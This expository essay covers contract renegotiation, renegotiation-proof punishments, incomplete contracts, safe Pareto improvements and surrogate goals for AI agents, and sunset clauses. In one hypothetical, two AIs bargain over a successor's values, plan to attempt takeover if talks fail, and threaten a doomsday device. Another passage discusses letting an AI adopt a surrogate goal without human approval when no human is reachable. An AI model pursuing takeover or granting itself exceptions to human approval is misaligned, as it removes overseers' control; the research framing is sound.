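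The same thing happens to a seller who tries to hold out for a high price. Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, found that a long-term contract open to renegotiation can lead to much the same outcome as having no long-term commitment. For example, a customer is equally likely to value database access at $10 or $4, and providing it costs the seller nothing. A firm price of $10 would earn the seller $5 on average. But if the customer refuses, the seller will suspect that the customer values access at only $4, in which case both would gain from a lower price.

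Suppose a customer values access at $10 and expects the price to drop to $4 after one refusal. Each round of delay costs each side 10% of whatever it gets. Waiting is worth $5.40 to this customer, so they will pay at most $4.60 now. The seller's average falls to $4.10.

Sometimes the parties can prevent renegotiation by changing their situation instead of the contract's terms. Dewatripont and Maskin show that it can help if first-period decisions are hard to reverse, or if the insurer deliberately doesn't monitor some of them.

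They also apply the idea to lending. Suppose a bad project needs $1 in each of two periods and returns $1.50 at the end. It isn't worth starting, but once the first dollar is spent, a second dollar brings back $1.50. A lender with plenty of money will therefore refinance the project, and its owner, knowing this, will start it. A lender with only $1 can't refinance it, and a new lender who knows less about the project may be unwilling to. But small lenders also discourage good projects that take a long time to pay off.

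### Punishments that both sides would rather skip

Renegotiation can also undermine cooperation that depends on the threat of future punishment. Suppose two agents play the following Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with no last round.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A: 2; B: 2 | A: 0; B: 3 |
| **A defects** | A: 3; B: 0 | A: 1; B: 1 |

Each agent values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ (the discount factor) of the same payoff now. One plan is to cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. An agent that defects gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, so no agent gains overall by defecting if δ is at least 1/2.

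But after a defection, the plan gives each agent 1 per round forever, when each could get 2 by cooperating again. Both would rather forgive the defection, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter it. The threat to use the old file format in the earlier data-sharing example fails for the same reason.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, proposed a condition that rules out such threats. A plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if no agent can ever gain by departing from it alone, and if it never leaves both agents with a worse future than it would have given them after a different history. Permanent mutual punishment fails this condition because a future of 1 each is worse for both agents than a future of 2 each. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently arrived at the same condition.

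A shorter punishment passes the test. If A defects, then in the next round A must cooperate while B defects, and after that both cooperate again. If A defects during its punishment, the punishment restarts the next round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A never defects** | A: 2; B: 2 | A: 2; B: 2 | A: 2; B: 2 | A: 2; B: 2 |
| **A defects, then accepts punishment** | A: 3; B: 0 | A: 0; B: 3 | A: 2; B: 2 | A: 2; B: 2 |
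| **A defects, then resists once** | A: 3; B: 0 | A: 1; B: 1 | A: 0; B: 3 | A: 2; B: 2 |

A gains 1 by defecting in round 1, then loses 2 in the next round. It gains nothing overall if 2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2. Resisting the punishment in round 2 would also gain A 1 and lose it 2 in the round after, so A accepts the punishment under the same condition. B is glad to carry it out because B gets 3, the most anyone can get in a round.

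A would like to skip the punishment, but B would not agree. If the punishment goes ahead and δ is 0.9, the payoffs from round 2 onwards are worth the same as 1.8 per round to A and 2.1 per round to B. Going straight back to cooperating would give each of them 2 per round. Neither option is better for both agents, so they would not renegotiate.

In this game, renegotiation doesn't make cooperation harder to sustain, since both plans need a discount factor of at least 1/2. Farrell and Maskin warn that this is unusual. Their general theorem is that, when players are patient enough, a pair of average payoffs can survive renegotiation if each player can be punished in a way that meets two conditions. The punishment must hold the offender below its agreed payoff, even if the offender responds as well as it can, and it must give the victim at least its own agreed payoff. *A Note on "Renegotiation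 in Repeated Games"* (2017) corrected a mistake in the proof, and these conditions still suffice.

Some games have no such punishment. In Farrell and Maskin's version of stone-scissors-paper, the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they choose the same object. Players average 1/3 if they choose at random, and could average 1/2 by taking turns to win. But any way of limiting one player's best available payoff to a given amount leaves the other player with no more than that amount. Players who can renegotiate therefore cannot do better than choosing at random, however patient they are.

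The condition also affects how the parties can share their gains. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms with equal costs that collude to maximize their joint profit. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each must get more than a ninth of the profit. If they compete on price, each must get almost a third. A less equal split would leave no punishment that the victim was willing to carry out.

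Weak renegotiation-proofness is an incomplete test. Two agents that defect in every round pass it, because their plan never offers them anything better to return to. A stronger condition also compares the plan with other weakly renegotiation-proof plans, but some games have no plan that meets it. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Ray (2006) gives an example with a fixed number of rounds in which a lender and a borrower can sustain large loans only part of the time, and their cooperation periodically breaks down. With three or more players, a subgroup may also make its own deal, and Farrell and Maskin doubt that their conditions suit such games.

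Another rule lets either player insist on returning to the original plan at any time. Farrell and Maskin report that DeMarzo studied this rule in 1988 and found that, in a class of two-player games, sufficiently patient players could again sustain any payoffs better than the least they could guarantee themselves. A deal to skip a punishment is worth little if the other side can bring the punishment back later. Two software agents could include this rule in their code, as long as they could not agree to delete it.

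### When the contract has gaps

In the cases covered so far, renegotiation mostly does harm, because the parties could have written everything relevant into the original contract. Real contracts leave things out because nobody can list every contingency. Hart and Moore (1988) start from this fact in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* and ask how far a built-in procedure for revising the price can fill the gaps.

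Suppose a buyer and a seller fix a price of 50 for a component. The buyer later finds that it is worth only 40, and making it would cost the seller 30. The buyer would refuse to pay 50, and the two would lose a joint gain of 10. If they can renegotiate, they can agree on a price between 30 and 40. The possibility of such gains is also the best argument for letting AI agents revise contracts they signed in a hurry. When both sides discover that they overlooked something, they can correct it without asking a judge to decide whether they really did.

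However, the prospect of bargaining later can discourage investment now. Suppose the component is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 60 to make. The seller could cut that cost to 40 by spending 12 on better tools. If the two have no binding price and will split the gains from trade equally, the tools would raise the seller's share from 20 to 30. That increase of 10 doesn't cover the price of the tools, so the seller doesn't buy them, even though they would have saved 20. Hart and Moore found that the parties' freedom to replace a contract severely limits what a built-in revision procedure can achieve. In one of their examples, the parties invest too little.

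The parties can do better if they design the renegotiation itself. Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994) showed in *Renegotiation Design With Unverifiable Information* that a contract can typically produce efficient investment if it sets what happens when talks fail and which side has the bargaining power.

In the example, the contract could say that the seller must deliver at a price of 80 unless both sides agree to something else, and that only the buyer may propose a change. The buyer will never offer more than it needs to, so the seller earns what it would from delivering at 80. That is 20 without the tools and 40 with them, so it buys the tools. Any further gain goes to the buyer, which gives it the right incentive to invest in making the component more useful.

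The default has to suit the circumstances. If the buyer will need the component only half the time, the tools save just 10 on average, less than the 12 they cost. But a seller with a guaranteed sale would still expect to save the full 20 and buy them. Guaranteeing only half the quantity, at half the price, corrects this because the tools would then be worth only 10 to the seller.

These rules work only if the parties cannot get around them. If a platform for AI agents accepted proposals only from the buyer, the seller could still send a counteroffer through another channel and threaten to be slow or uncooperative until the buyer accepted it. Aghion and colleagues therefore assume that the renegotiation can be monitored under the contract.

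### Contracts meant to impress an outsider

Two parties may also sign a contract to influence a third. Dewatripont and Maskin describe a 1988 model by Dewatripont in which a firm promises its workers high severance pay to keep a rival out of its market. The promise makes cutting staff expensive, so the rival expects the firm to keep its output high and leave little room for a newcomer.

Suppose a rival enters. If the firm keeps its staff, it gets 2 and the workers get 1 more than they could earn elsewhere. If it cuts staff, it gets 5 but owes 4 in severance, which leaves it with 1. The firm therefore keeps its staff, and the rival loses money.

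| After the rival has entered | Firm | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the staff** | 2 | 1 |
| **Cut staff and pay severance of 4** | 1 | 4 |
| **Agree on severance of 2 and cut staff** | 3 | 2 |

Once the rival has entered, the firm and its workers both gain by reducing the severance to 2. A rival who foresees this will enter. The contract can still deter entry if the firm and its workers don't know enough about each other to agree on a change quickly. For example, if only the workers know how easily they could find other jobs, the firm may offer too little at first, so output may stay high long enough to hurt the rival.

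A secret change is harder for the counterparty to deal with. Suppose A publicly tells its delegate to refuse anything below 60% of a prize, but privately tells it to accept 40% if the counterparty refuses to give 60%. The private instruction makes no difference if the counterparty agrees to 60%, and if it refuses, A gets 40% instead of nothing. A has no reason not to give the private instruction, so the counterparty should assume it exists and ignore the public one. In 1991 the economist Michael Katz analysed delegation under contracts that rivals cannot observe.

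The parties could agree to pay a large sum to a third party if they ever change the contract. But they could bribe the third party to waive the payment, as in Schelling's example of the house buyer. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that outsiders known to be incorruptible could sell their services as the third party. A smart contract could instead destroy the parties' deposit if they change the contract, which would leave nobody to bribe.

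But the parties may not need to change the original contract. In the hidden-effort example, the employer could make a separate deal to pay the worker 26 in return for whatever the original contract pays out. A public ledger would show the original contract running as written, but the worker would bear no risk and have no reason to try. Attar and colleagues consider side deals that add to the original contract without replacing it, and describe a modified coin-toss contract that can deter them.

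Even sealed hardware cannot show that an agent's owner has no side agreement elsewhere, so a commitment is safer if it makes side deals useless than if the counterparty has to trust that none exist. For example, a delegate that has destroyed its ability to accept 40% cannot accept it, whatever its owner has privately agreed to.

### When talking costs almost nothing

People who renegotiate have to meet, haggle and sometimes pay lawyers. This time and expense can protect a commitment. Rubinstein and Wolinsky found in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences* that the set of workable contracts becomes much larger when renegotiation takes time. If changing a contract would cost the parties 6 in total, they will leave in place a penalty that wastes 5, so they can use it as a threat. Programs that can agree on new terms for a fraction of a cent would remove the penalty, so they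 could not use it as a threat.

Faster bargaining also hurts the seller who wants to hold out for $10. If a round of delay reduces the deal's value to each side by 0.1% instead of 10%, a customer who expects the price to drop to $4 will pay only about half a cent more than that to avoid waiting. Two programs can also have time to replace a contract between the effort and the outcome, even when that gap might have been too short for people to do so. A designer can restore the delay with a minimum notice period for amendments, or fix the terms until the result is known.

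More rounds of bargaining are not always harmful. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, a fixed number of rounds has the same effect as one, because all the bargaining happens in the last round. Attar and colleagues show that a version of their coin-toss contract can still work with no limit on the number of rounds, if each round has some chance of being the last.

Other assumptions change when programs can inspect each other. If the parties can verify an agent's effort from a log, the contract can pay for that effort directly and the agent need not bear any risk. The hidden-effort problem also disappears if the agent is indifferent to risk, as a program working for a large company might be on small tasks. But inspection also removes some protections. The severance contract could deter the firm's rival only because the firm and its workers didn't know everything about each other. If their agents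 could read each other's code, they might agree to lower the severance as soon as the rival entered.

A public record of amendments could make a party more careful about changing terms. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2024) study a principal that offers short contracts to several agents and is tempted to change the terms after learning how efficient an agent is. If the principal breaks a promise, the agents see it and stop revealing information. When the players are patient enough, this can lead every agent to reveal its information, one at a time. A company that buys from many AI agents might keep its promises for the same reason, provided the agents can see its record and it cannot start again under a new name.

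When parties can communicate easily, they can more easily agree to repair a mistake in a contract, but also to cancel a useful threat. A smart contract can block amendments that a court would allow, but whoever holds the upgrade rights can make renegotiation possible again. To allow repairs without losing the threat, a designer can limit which changes are possible in the code. For example, the code could let the parties correct a delivery address at any time but not change a payment after the work is done and before the result is known. The designer would still have to prevent side deals that have the same effect as a blocked change.

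## Programs that renegotiate to avoid conflict

The parties to a contract can agree to change it after signing. Software agents can also build such an agreement into their commitments beforehand, so that each keeps its demands but both avoid the worst result if the demands clash.

Renegotiation is easiest to study in a program game, where each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, so both cooperate.

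Chicken is harder because the players may disagree about what counts as an improvement. For example, a player who is confident that the other will swerve expects to do worse if they commit to a coin toss to decide who yields, and a player who isn't has a reason to pretend to be confident.

### Improving on an outcome nobody can predict

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes a way to avoid this disagreement. A safe Pareto improvement leaves no agent worse off, whatever the agents' original strategies were, so the players don't need to predict who would have won.

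In the main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a delegate, who can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. A country with an army can invade one that has none, so both delegates will raise armies. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war.

The countries can instead tell their delegates not to raise an army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. Each country gives this instruction only if the other does too.

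| | With armies | Without armies, as the delegates are told to see it | Without armies, as the countries see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3 each | −3 each | 1 each |
| **One demands** | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| **Neither demands** | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The delegates face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If those demands clash, each country gets 1 instead of −3. The argument assumes that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Both assumptions are mild, but the delegates must actually bargain as if a harmless clash were a war.

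A surrogate goal applies a similar idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year. Suppose a company's agent protects customer records that a blackmailer might destroy. The company could make the agent care just as much about a worthless file. If destroying the file is slightly easier for the blackmailer, the blackmailer will threaten the file instead. The agent gives in as often as before, but if the blackmailer carries out the threat, the customers lose nothing.

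*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that a surrogate goal leaves the blackmailer no worse off, whereas a commitment never to give in would harm the blackmailer. But the blackmailer has to believe that the agent cares about the file.

### How a renegotiation program works

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, gave each player a program with two parts. One is a default program, which contains the player's ordinary bargaining strategy. The other is a rule that proposes improvements on bad outcomes. The whole program follows these steps:

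1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both defaults played each other.
3. If the result would be a conflict, it proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both players.
4. If the other program proposes the same outcome, both adopt it. Otherwise, both carry out the default result.

DiGiovanni describes two AIs, A and B, negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. If they fail to agree, each will try to take over. A's default is to demand a 50% share for its own values whatever happens. B's default is to demand 80% and trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total 130%, so B would trigger the device.

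| | Against a program that doesn't renegotiate | Against a program that does |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Demands 50% | Demands 50%, and after a refusal proposes a takeover contest without the device |
| **B** | Demands 80% and triggers the device after a refusal | Demands 80%, and after a refusal proposes a takeover contest without the device |

Neither AI lowers its demand, and they still fail to agree. But both prefer a contest without the device and both proposed one, so the contest takes place without it.

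B keeps the device as a threat. If A's default yields to it, the second step produces a deal at 80%, and there is no conflict to renegotiate. B loses the device only after the threat has failed. However, B could lose bargaining power if A's designers choose a tougher default because they know about the renegotiation.

### Agreeing on which improvement to make

If two programs propose different improvements, their original conflict remains. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the selection problem. DiGiovanni and co-authors solve part of it by letting each program offer a set of outcomes.

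*Update for readers*, a plain-language account of their work, uses the example of two nations that can divide a territory worth 100. If they don't agree, they fight a war and each loses 50. The table shows how different offers would change the result if the nations' default demands clash and they can leave some of the territory unused.

| What the programs will accept instead of war | Aliceland gets | Bobbesia gets |
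|---|---|---|
| Aliceland accepts only a 70–30 split, and Bobbesia only 40–60 | −50 | −50 |
| Aliceland accepts anything that gives Bobbesia at most 30, and Bobbesia anything that gives Aliceland at most 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Each accepts only outcomes that give the other exactly 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, the sets overlap even though the nations still disagree about the best split. A selection rule then chooses an outcome from the overlap that neither side could improve on without leaving the overlap or hurting the other. The nations have to use the same selection rule, but this shouldn't start another dispute, because a nation that dislikes the rule can get the same result by changing the set it offers.

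The third case shows the least that the programs can guarantee. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would help one player without hurting another. Each nation's worst efficient outcome is to concede the whole territory and get 0. Aliceland can safely offer outcomes that give Bobbesia exactly 0, because Bobbesia could have got that much by conceding everything. Bobbesia can make the same kind of offer to Aliceland. Both sets of offers include the outcome where each nation gets 0, which is 50 better for each than war.

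Each program must also be able to adjust its set after reading the other program. Suppose Bobbesia would accept a loss of 10 to avoid a war, in an outcome that gives Aliceland 60. If Aliceland also offered every program an outcome in which each side gets 0, the selection rule might choose that outcome, and Aliceland would get 0 instead of 60. Aliceland should therefore offer it only to programs it would otherwise go to war with.

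### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem says that nobody ends up with less than their worst efficient outcome, which is what they could have got by conceding fully. It doesn't assume that the players correctly predict each other's programs. Each player chooses the program that does best according to its own beliefs, which may be wrong. The theorem does assume that:

- The players know all the payoffs and can read each other's programs exactly.
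- They submit their programs independently.
- They can reach intermediate outcomes, for example by drawing lots.
- Adding outcomes that are better for everyone never makes the selection rule choose something worse for anyone.
- Each player is sure that the others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding the safe outcomes to its set.
- A player that expects to do equally well with two sets chooses the larger one.

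Under these conditions, the owner of any program that might leave someone below the guaranteed level expects to do at least as well by adding the safe outcomes to its set. If all the players do this, their sets overlap and everyone gets at least the guaranteed payoff. The result also holds for more than two players.

In the earlier game of Chicken, a driver gets −1 for yielding when the other holds firm, −0.1 if both yield, and −10 in a crash. The programs therefore guarantee each driver an average of at least −1. No pair of moves gives both drivers exactly −1, but their programs could randomize together so that the drivers crash with a 1 in 11 chance and otherwise both yield. Each driver's average is then (−10 × 1/11) + (−0.1 × 10/11) = −1. The guarantee makes a crash much less likely but doesn't rule it out.

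The programs cannot guarantee anything better. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that in almost any bargaining game, players whose beliefs satisfy the theorem's assumptions can still end up barely above the guaranteed level, even if they renegotiate many times and must improve the outcome in every round.

If each nation believes that the other will make slightly better offers each round until it concedes 99 of the 100 units, each does best by offering almost nothing while it waits. The programs would then prevent a war, but the nations might end up with only 1 unit each and leave the other 98 unused.

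### Will agents demand more?

When conflict is less harmful, agents have a reason to take more risks. Suppose Aliceland can demand either 60, which Bobbesia would accept 90% of the time, or 80, which it would accept 70% of the time.

| Aliceland's demand | Average if a refusal leads to war | Average if a refusal leads to 0 each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 49 | 54 |
| 80 | 41 | 56 |

Aliceland should demand 60 if a refusal means war, but 80 with the renegotiation programs. Bobbesia then gets 20 instead of 40 when it accepts, so it may prefer not to use a renegotiation program. The theorem does not rule this out, because it takes each player's default strategy as given and covers only whether the player should add renegotiation to it.

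DiGiovanni considers two conditions that could reassure Bobbesia. One is participation independence, which means that Aliceland demands what it would have demanded if Bobbesia had not taken part. Bobbesia's bargaining position is then no worse than if it had refused to join. Agents that submit their programs independently can meet this condition by keeping their default demands when they renegotiate.

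Foreknowledge independence is stricter, because it requires Aliceland to make the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that Bobbesia would not take part. In the example, Aliceland might write a program that demands 80 from everyone because it expects Bobbesia to take part. This program satisfies participation independence, since its demand doesn't depend on what Bobbesia actually does. It fails foreknowledge independence, since Aliceland would have demanded only 60 if it had known that a refusal would mean war.

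If Bobbesia then turns out not to have a renegotiation program, the chance of war is 30% instead of 10%. That seems a strong reason to want the stricter condition, though researchers have not settled whether agents need it for joining to be worthwhile. The condition is also hard to meet, because a developer who expects conflict to do little harm may make many small decisions differently over the years, and nobody could detect this from any single line of code.

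One possible remedy is to give an AI a surrogate goal before it decides what to demand. The AI then cares about threats against that goal and has no reason to discount them. If its designers set the demands first, they may ask for too much, because threats against the surrogate goal don't affect anything the designers value.

### What each side has to verify

Bobbesia can see what Aliceland demands, but it also needs to know what Aliceland would have demanded from a Bobbesia that refused to renegotiate. In a program game, it can find out by running Aliceland's program on a different input. Nobody can yet do this reliably with an AI whose decisions come from a large neural network. The owner could also replace the network between the test and the negotiation, unless sealed hardware prevents it.

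DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might need less verification. If a developer gives an AI a surrogate goal and lets it handle the whole negotiation, counterparties might only have to check that the developer changed the goal. Whether this is enough is still an open question, because checking a neural network's goals may be no easier than predicting its behavior.

The assumption that nobody will punish renegotiation is also questionable. The argument for it is that Aliceland offers better terms only if Bobbesia doesn't bargain harder because of them, so bargaining harder would leave Bobbesia worse off. But Bobbesia might not look at Aliceland's program that closely. It might follow a crude rule, such as demanding more from anyone whose program renegotiates, because it fears that studying the details would let Aliceland influence it.

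Lukas Finnveden found a more specific problem in the algorithm that offers sets of outcomes. The program adds the safe outcomes for any counterpart that uses the same kind of algorithm, however little that counterpart offers in return. Suppose Bobbesia would have accepted a 60–40 split to avoid a war. If Bobbesia knows that Aliceland will always offer at least 0 each, it can refuse everything except 0 each and splits that give it 90 or more. Bobbesia has much less to lose by holding out, because failing to agree on a split would leave it with 0 instead of −50.

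The proof still follows from its assumptions, but the flaw makes one of them hard to believe, since Bobbesia may well respond to the safe outcomes by offering less. The proposed repair is for Aliceland to add the safe outcomes only if Bobbesia's set is no more restrictive than it would have been without them. *Update for readers* describes this repair as promising but uncertain. The repair also makes the programs depend even more on verifying what the other side would otherwise have done.

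The theorem's assumption that agents commit independently may matter less. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the main argument did not seem to need that assumption, but researchers still have to check this. An agent that commits first and broadcasts its program can influence what the others submit, which could change their reasons for renegotiating.

### Promises that others can check only afterwards

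Countries and companies cannot usually show each other how they make decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, ask what players can achieve if others can check only whether they kept their promises. Courts or the threat of a bad reputation can enforce such promises.

In one example, two countries dispute part of a newly navigable seaway. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Either could also claim the whole seaway, including the part that belongs to the other, but a country that did this alone would provoke outrage and receive a payoff of −10. If both did it and only one sent its navy, their payoffs would be 8 and −1, for a total of 7, compared with a total of 5 when one country takes the disputed part by force.

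The countries can use this larger total without agreeing on who should win. Each secretly writes down "navy" or "announcement", and both reveal their choices at the same time. They have already promised to turn each pair of choices into real actions that give each country 0.6 times its usual payoff from that pair, plus 2.

| What they write | Usual payoffs | Payoffs under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
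| **Both write "announcement"** | 2 each | 3.2 each |
| **One writes "navy"** | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| **Both write "navy"** | −10 each | −4 each |

The published table gives −5.5 for the last case, but the formula gives −4. To get averages of 5 and 2, the countries draw lots with a two-thirds chance of 8 and −1 and a one-third chance of −1 and 8. To get −4 each, they toss a coin to choose between war and joint control. The same formula changes all the payoffs, so each country has the same reasons as before to choose "navy" or "announcement".

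The countries don't have to read each other's minds or code, but they must obey the lots. A country that draws −1 will be tempted to back out, and one that loses the coin toss will be tempted to avoid the war it is then required to fight. The enforcement has to be strong enough to overcome both temptations.

This method cannot improve ordinary Chicken. When one driver yields, the outcome is already efficient, so the method has to leave those payoffs unchanged. There are two such outcomes, one for each winner, and a straight-line formula that leaves two different payoffs unchanged must leave every payoff unchanged. To do better, the drivers would need to reveal credibly what they would otherwise have done, for example by letting each other read their programs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if all the players can do this, they can find a safe improvement whenever their usual play might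 produce an inefficient outcome.

The players could also promise not to use certain actions. But deciding whether a safe improvement of this kind exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game.

Money can sometimes replace transparency. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a version of Chicken in which two drivers get −9 each if they crash, 3 each if they both swerve, and 5 and 1 if only one swerves. The drivers write down their moves instead of making them. If both write "drive on", they both swerve, but each pays 12 to an outside bettor. Each is left with −9, the same as if they had crashed, so neither has a reason to choose differently.

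The drivers sell the right to these payments in advance and share the proceeds. A bettor who thinks there is a 1 in 36 chance of a clash would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67. Each driver therefore gains about 0.33, and the bettor receives the value that a crash would have destroyed.

The sale must not affect how the drivers play. They could raise the price by first committing to drive on, so they must make no other commitments before the sale. The bettor must have no influence over them. They should not learn the price until afterwards, in case it reveals how likely the bettor thinks a clash is. The drivers also need to be able to pay.

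To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Written choices combined with payments between the players produced safe improvements more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But payments made it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because the players could divide the gains in more ways.

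### Leaving room for a later agreement

An agent can use these methods only if its earlier commitments allow them. If two AIs have each locked a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, the successors can still renegotiate if the lock covers only the demand, but not if it also fixes what they must do after a refusal.

A sensible safety rule could have the same effect. In DiGiovanni's example, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then kills everyone who could approve a change, the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal, even to prevent further destruction. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. The developers would still need to define a surrogate goal precisely and stop the AI from wrongly concluding that it cannot reach anyone.

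For a bargaining commitment, the results above suggest what a minimal amendment clause would have to preserve:

- The agent makes the same demands as it would have made without the clause.
- It treats counterparties that do not renegotiate exactly as before.
- It changes its actions only when the original commitments would have led to conflict.
- It accepts only outcomes that are no worse for anyone and that the other side has also agreed to accept.
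- It withdraws the offer if the other side has become more demanding because of it.

B's commitment to the doomsday device could include a renegotiation clause that applies only to counterparties that also renegotiate. A counterparty that didn't renegotiate would still face the same demand and the same device, so the clause would not make the threat less credible to it. An end date or an easy exit, by contrast, would weaken the threat against everyone. However, the counterparty has to be able to confirm that the clause is this narrow. If it suspects that B could use the clause to abandon the threat whenever a refusal proved harmful to B, it has a reason to test B by refusing.

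An agent may also have to adopt the renegotiation clause before it makes any other bargaining commitments. DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if they are adopted this early. If an agent rushes to fix its demands and plans to add the clause later, its counterparties may no longer trust how it chose those demands.

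## Sunset clauses in laws and treaties

A sunset clause, unlike a renegotiation clause, ends a law, agency or treaty on a set date unless the people in charge renew it. Legislatures have used such clauses for centuries, so there is a long record of what people do as an end date approaches.

### Who has to act

A full sunset scheme has an expiry date, a review before that date, a default outcome if nobody acts, and a rule about who must agree to a renewal. Renewing a US federal law takes the same steps as passing a new one, so both chambers of Congress must vote for it and the president must normally sign it. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in their default, but that the default matters a great deal because passing any law is so difficult.

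A review clause makes people reconsider a rule but leaves it in force unless they act. Since 1998, for example, the Federal Communications Commission has had to review its rules for telecommunications companies every two years and decide whether competition has made any of them unnecessary.

| | If nobody acts | What one chamber of Congress can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Sunset clause** | The law ends | End the law by refusing to renew it |
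| **Review clause** | The law continues | Keep the law by refusing to repeal it |

Elbridge Gerry, a member of the first Congress, argued for an end date on import duties because, without one, the president or a single chamber could block repeal.

An end date also gives new bargaining power to anyone whose consent is needed for renewal. Suppose two companies' agents share data under an agreement worth 6 a year to A and 2 to B. Under a review clause, they keep sharing on the same terms unless both want a change. Under a sunset clause, B can refuse to renew unless A pays. If they split the total gain of 8 equally, A will pay B 2 a year, where before it paid nothing.

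### Texas since 1977

Texas has one of the longest records of sunset reviews. Under a 1977 law, most state agencies have an expiry date, and each must show before then that it still provides a necessary service. A 12-member commission holds hearings and makes recommendations. If the legislature doesn't pass a law to keep an agency, the agency has a year to wind up its work before it closes. In 2008 the commission was reviewing more than 150 agencies on a 12-year cycle (Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, 2008). Most courts and public universities are exempt.

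The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* gives these totals since 1977:

| Outcome | Number | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Abolished outright | 42 | 7% |
| Abolished, with work transferred or merged | 54 | 9% |
| Neither | 507 | 84% |
| **All reviews of agencies and programs** | **603** | **100%** |

The 507 reviews include repeat reviews of the same agencies, so even a low rate of abolition can add up. If every review carried the same 16% risk of abolition or merger, about half of all agencies would be abolished or merged within four reviews, which take 48 years. About a quarter would be abolished outright.

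The reviews themselves are cheap. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission spent $37.2 million between 1982 and 2013, about $1.2 million a year, and estimated that its recommendations had gained the state $945.6 million, or about $25 for every dollar spent. Its more recent estimate, which starts in 1985, is $17 per dollar. Both figures are the commission's own estimates of its usefulness, and they leave out the cost of the time agencies spend preparing. Lawmakers might also have made some of the savings without a deadline. About half the American states passed similar laws after 1976, but Gersen reports that enthusiasm faded quickly because the reviews took a lot of work and the benefits seemed small or uncertain.

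The default can also threaten agencies that nobody means to abolish. In 2009 a bill to continue the Texas transport department failed, and the legislature needed a short special session to save it, according to the Texas Comptroller. The same problem was the main reason for another special session in 2017. The Comptroller's *The Texas Sunset Review Process* says that rescuing several agencies was the key to moving on to that session's other topics. When almost everyone wants an agency to survive, anyone who can delay its renewal can ask for something in return for letting it pass.

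A review can do some good without the threat of expiry. The commission's *Report to the 85th Legislature* (2017) recommended many improvements to five bodies that had no expiry clause. But the legislature would have had to pass a bill to abolish any of them.

### What an end date does for a law

The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this rule because it would force legislators to debate the army regularly and give the opposition a chance to warn the public. Gersen adds that an end date is most useful when the first decision is likely to be wrong. After a shock such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, legislators may be unable to resist demands for action, even though they know little about the new danger and the public may be overestimating it. A temporary law lets them act immediately and decide later, with better information, whether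 to continue. If the first decision was right, renewal takes time and gives opponents another chance to defeat a good law.

This assumes that legislators think as hard about temporary laws as about permanent ones. They may pass a temporary law carelessly because it will expire, then renew it out of habit. Kysar (2011) rejects the claim that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

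Temporary laws also make poor experiments when people change their behavior because of the end date. A company offered a two-year tax break may bring forward investments it would have made anyway, which makes the tax break look more effective than it is. A company facing a two-year rule that requires expensive new equipment may wait for it to expire, which makes the rule look useless. As Gersen notes, legislators who trust these results may renew bad laws and drop good ones.

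### Do temporary laws become permanent?

Critics of sunset clauses often claim that temporary measures never end. Gersen's examples include several that did.

| Law | First term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy Act of 1800 | 5 years | Congress repealed it after 3 |
| Independent counsel law of 1978 | 5 years | Congress renewed it several times, then let it lapse |
| Assault weapons ban of 1994 | 10 years | Congress let it lapse |
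| Patriot Act surveillance powers of 2001 | About 4 years | Congress extended them briefly, then renewed most of them in 2006 |

Tax breaks had equally varied outcomes. Congress let one for employer-funded legal services expire in 1992 but made another for low-income housing permanent. It also extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. There was no comprehensive count, so Gersen relies on examples to conclude that neither automatic renewal nor automatic expiry is normal.

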